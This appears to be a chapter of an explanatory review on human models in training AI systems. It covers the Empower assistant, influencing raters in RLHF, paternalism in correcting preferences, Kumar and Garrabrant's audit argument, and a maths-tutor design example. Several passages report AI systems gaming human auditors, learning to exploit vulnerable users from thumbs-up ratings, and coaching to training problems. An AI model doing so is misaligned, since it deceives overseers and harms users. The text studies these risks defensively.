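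Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems. On 554 other problems, a simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant trained to imitate fixed lengths of text. The language model Gemma-3-27B-it both wrote the training solutions and played the programmer, which probably helped Empower predict what came next. Empower still beat the baselines when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the programmer.

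Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each without knowing which was which. One used Empower, and the other was the same underlying model with no extra training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
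| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but participants did not find Empower's suggestions significantly more relevant. Empower made fewer and shorter suggestions, so people may have just liked being interrupted less. An assistant trained to write equally short suggestions that stopped at random places would have been a better comparison. This study also used η = 4, which allows a suggestion with a total probability as low as 6%, so the assistant could continue past some real decisions.

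Empower needs no ratings and infers no reward, but it assumes that a language model's probabilities match what the programmer would write, and that people would accept any text they would have written themselves. Neither assumption is safe with beginners. If a beginner always makes the same mistake, a model that predicts the beginner well will suggest that mistake.

Empowerment also raises the question of whose influence to increase, since helping one person can take options from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this problem. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining people's power fairly across the population and over time. Its measure of power explicitly depends on a model of humans, which can include their limited rationality and what they expect others to do.

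Even so, empowerment may be a useful check on other objectives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with assistants, found that severe cases of potential disempowerment were rare. But so many people use assistants that thousands of potentially disempowering conversations still take place every day. The study warns that training for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' influence in the long run.

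### Changing the raters instead of the model

The opposite approach is to keep a strong assumption and change the raters. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned a delivery game with known points, then compared pairs of routes. The researchers tried to get them to judge the routes by total reward or by regret, which measures how far a route falls short of the best possible decisions.

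Some participants saw each path's summed reward or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate it, and for a third group the researchers changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgement by summed reward, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage judgement by regret.

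| Change | People per condition | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Different question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Showing the number isn't practical because a real designer doesn't know the reward. Training is practical but tiring. Participants who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate in the second game, and their judgements moved no closer to the regret model. Untrained participants already followed that model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

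When judgements fitted the assumed model more closely, the reward learned from them was usually better. One exception was judgements based on summed reward, which fitted the model well after training in the same game but produced a comparatively poor reward. The researchers attribute this to the limited information in such judgements. Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, to encourage judgement by expected outcomes, but the only significant change was towards judgement by regret.

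The researchers say they changed how people expressed their reward and left the reward itself unchanged. That is plausible in this experiment because they had supplied the reward as points. Someone judging a chatbot's advice has no list of points to consult and may work out what they want while answering. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates people's preferences. On this view, a developer who trains raters to value decisive answers can't treat their ratings as independent evidence that people want decisive answers.

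Every question has some wording, so a designer cannot avoid influencing raters altogether. The researchers cite studies in which annotators changed their answers because they knew a system would learn from them. A designer can at least choose the question openly and ask some raters a differently worded one. If the ranking of answers changes with the wording, the designer has to decide which question fits the product. Influencing raters is easiest to defend when they are applying a stated standard, such as whether an explanation is correct, and hardest when the training is meant to discover what they value.

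### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Any human model that corrects the preferences raters or users express can be charged with it. Such a correction makes sense only if people have underlying preferences that differ from the ones they express, if the designer can identify those underlying preferences, and if the assistant should serve them.

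Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people have true preferences that cognitive biases can hide. Behavioural economists often make the same assumption, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise as mistaken in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They say it amounts to assuming a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that agent thinks. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, but students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the data don't show which price is the mistake.

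More intelligence might not settle such cases either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and a version of him with unlimited knowledge, reasoning ability and self-control. This version knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much healthier the fruit is. He may still be unable to rank them by reasoning, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes whichever is in front.

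Infante and colleagues acknowledge that their argument has limits. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, it's reasonable to assume that people want to pay less, and that someone who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher their paper criticised, replied to it, and *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which broadly concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the odd psychology but doesn't settle how much the mug is worth to someone, since a person could become consistent by changing either valuation.

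Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people choose from a complete ranking of their options. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which they can't weigh against each other. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may prefer neither without being indifferent. A reward model must still give each option a score.

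Even where a better preference exists, the designer has to find it. Horter and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works for the Linda problem, in which most people who read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mug experiment is just as well established, but it shows only that people value the mug inconsistently, not which valuation is right. The defence therefore works for errors that logic, arithmetic or later facts can expose, but is much weaker for differences in how people value things.

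Finally, an assistant that knows what someone would want on reflection might still have no right to act on it. Thoma (2020) notes that one merit of conventional welfare economics is its humility about other people's interests. Horter and colleagues reply that leaving biases in also affects people, because users may accept a biased assistant's advice with little question. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make a similar point about cafeterias. The manager has to put some food at the front, so any arrangement influences what customers choose. The comparison is imperfect because customers can still see the cake at the back, while users of an assistant may never see the answers that training has made rare.

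Hausman and Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish exploiting flaws in people's reasoning from persuading them with reasons, which leaves them in control. An assistant can give people reasons by stating the odds and explaining why they may feel larger than they are. This fits the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that developers should aim for the ideal of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy preferences. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants, does not pretend that hard choices have a best answer, and helps the person make an informed decision. Developers would need to agree on what this ideal requires, which is also contested, but people can debate a published standard more easily than a correction hidden in a loss function.

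Designers can most safely use a corrective human model to remove errors about facts and odds from the training signal. When an option's felt value differs from its considered value because of how much the user cares about a loss, the assistant should describe the choice and let the user decide.

### The case against human models

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to human models for a different reason. They argued that artificial general intelligence may be safer without such models, and they defined a human model broadly, as anything that predicts how people judge or behave.

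Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that a system that models human approval is harder to check. Suppose a system designs transport networks and only 10% of its designs are good. Human auditors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, so an approved design has a 50% chance of being good. If the system has learned to make bad designs that auditors approve 60% of the time, the chance falls to 14%. They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. The problem remains without a human model, because developers will keep revising a system until its results look right to them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this slower selection to be weaker than optimising directly against a model of approval.

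Bugs could also do more damage. A sign error in an objective about human welfare could make a system seek what people most want to avoid, while the same error in an objective about puzzles just makes it bad at puzzles. Knowledge of people's mistakes is useful for manipulating them, and if a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten what it cares about. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. Modelling people might also produce unintended agents inside the system, though they think it raises this risk only slightly.

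They list several replies to their own argument. It is unclear how to specify a useful task without a human model, since people leave out much of what they care about. Even a transport problem contains information about people, because people will use the network. For some jobs, modelling people may also give the best performance.

Today's assistants are built on language models that have already learned a great deal about people from human writing, so leaving psychology out of the loss does not produce an assistant without a human model. A simple loss does not prevent manipulation either. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned from thumbs-up ratings alone to exploit vulnerable users. A better human model can even reduce the danger, as when a correct belief model stops training from rewarding hidden errors.

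Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that designers should either model people very well or not at all, but their argument about audits supports a more gradual approach. A developer can use automatic checks wherever they exist and keep some tests and auditors completely separate from training.

### Choosing for a maths tutor

Suppose a company is building an assistant to help teenagers with algebra homework. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say maths homework is narrow enough for a single reward, since people broadly agree on how to weigh correctness against length. The company decides that the tutor should prepare students to solve similar problems on their own a week later. A program can check whether they do, so this part of the objective needs no assumption about how people judge.

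The simplest option would be to use students' thumbs-up ratings and a fixed formula. Suppose 65% of students prefer a full solution to a hint (all the figures about students here are invented). With the same settings as in the medicine example (β = 1 and τ = 0.1), the tutor will give the full solution 99.8% of the time. If hints teach more, the formula has predictably failed, because students are rating how easy the homework was.

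Simulating students would not fix this either. A language model playing a fourteen-year-old already knows algebra, so its later success is little evidence that the tutor taught it anything. The company should instead use a model learned from behaviour, fitted to real students' results. It can assign teaching methods at random so that it doesn't confuse a method's effect with differences between the students who ask for it and those who don't. Suppose that in a trial, these shares of students solve a similar problem a week later.

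| Method | Persistent students | Easily discouraged students | Average if 70% are persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 45% | 40% | 43.5% |
| Hints only | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| Hint, then the solution if the student stays stuck | 68% | 38% | 59% |

A trial with about 160 students per method would detect the difference between the first and third averages four times out of five. Measuring each group separately would require more students.

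Hints alone work well on average but poorly for discouraged students. Under a strict worst-case rule, the company would choose full solutions, because 40% is slightly better than 38%, but persistent students would lose 23 points. The company could instead choose the method with the highest average among those that leave no group more than five points worse off than full solutions would. This leads to the third method and protects the smaller group without letting that group's results alone decide the choice.

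Empowerment would be a poor main objective here. An assistant that completes predictable steps would do the routine algebra that beginners need to practise. The same assistant would suit an engineer who learned algebra years ago and wants to finish a design.

A test will not measure some qualities of a good reply, such as clarity and tact. The company could assess these by asking teachers which reply would better help this student solve the next problem alone. This wording influences the teachers, but openly, by having them apply the product's stated aim. The company could ask a second group a plainer question to show how much the wording affects the answers.

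If a student says the exam is in an hour and asks for the solution, the tutor can point out that trying the next step usually helps more, then give the solution. A school might reasonably set a stricter rule for its pupils, provided it tells them.

The company should also keep some follow-up problems out of training, along with the teachers who review conversations about them. If students' scores rise on the problems used for training but not on the others, the tutor has probably learned to coach students for those specific problems.
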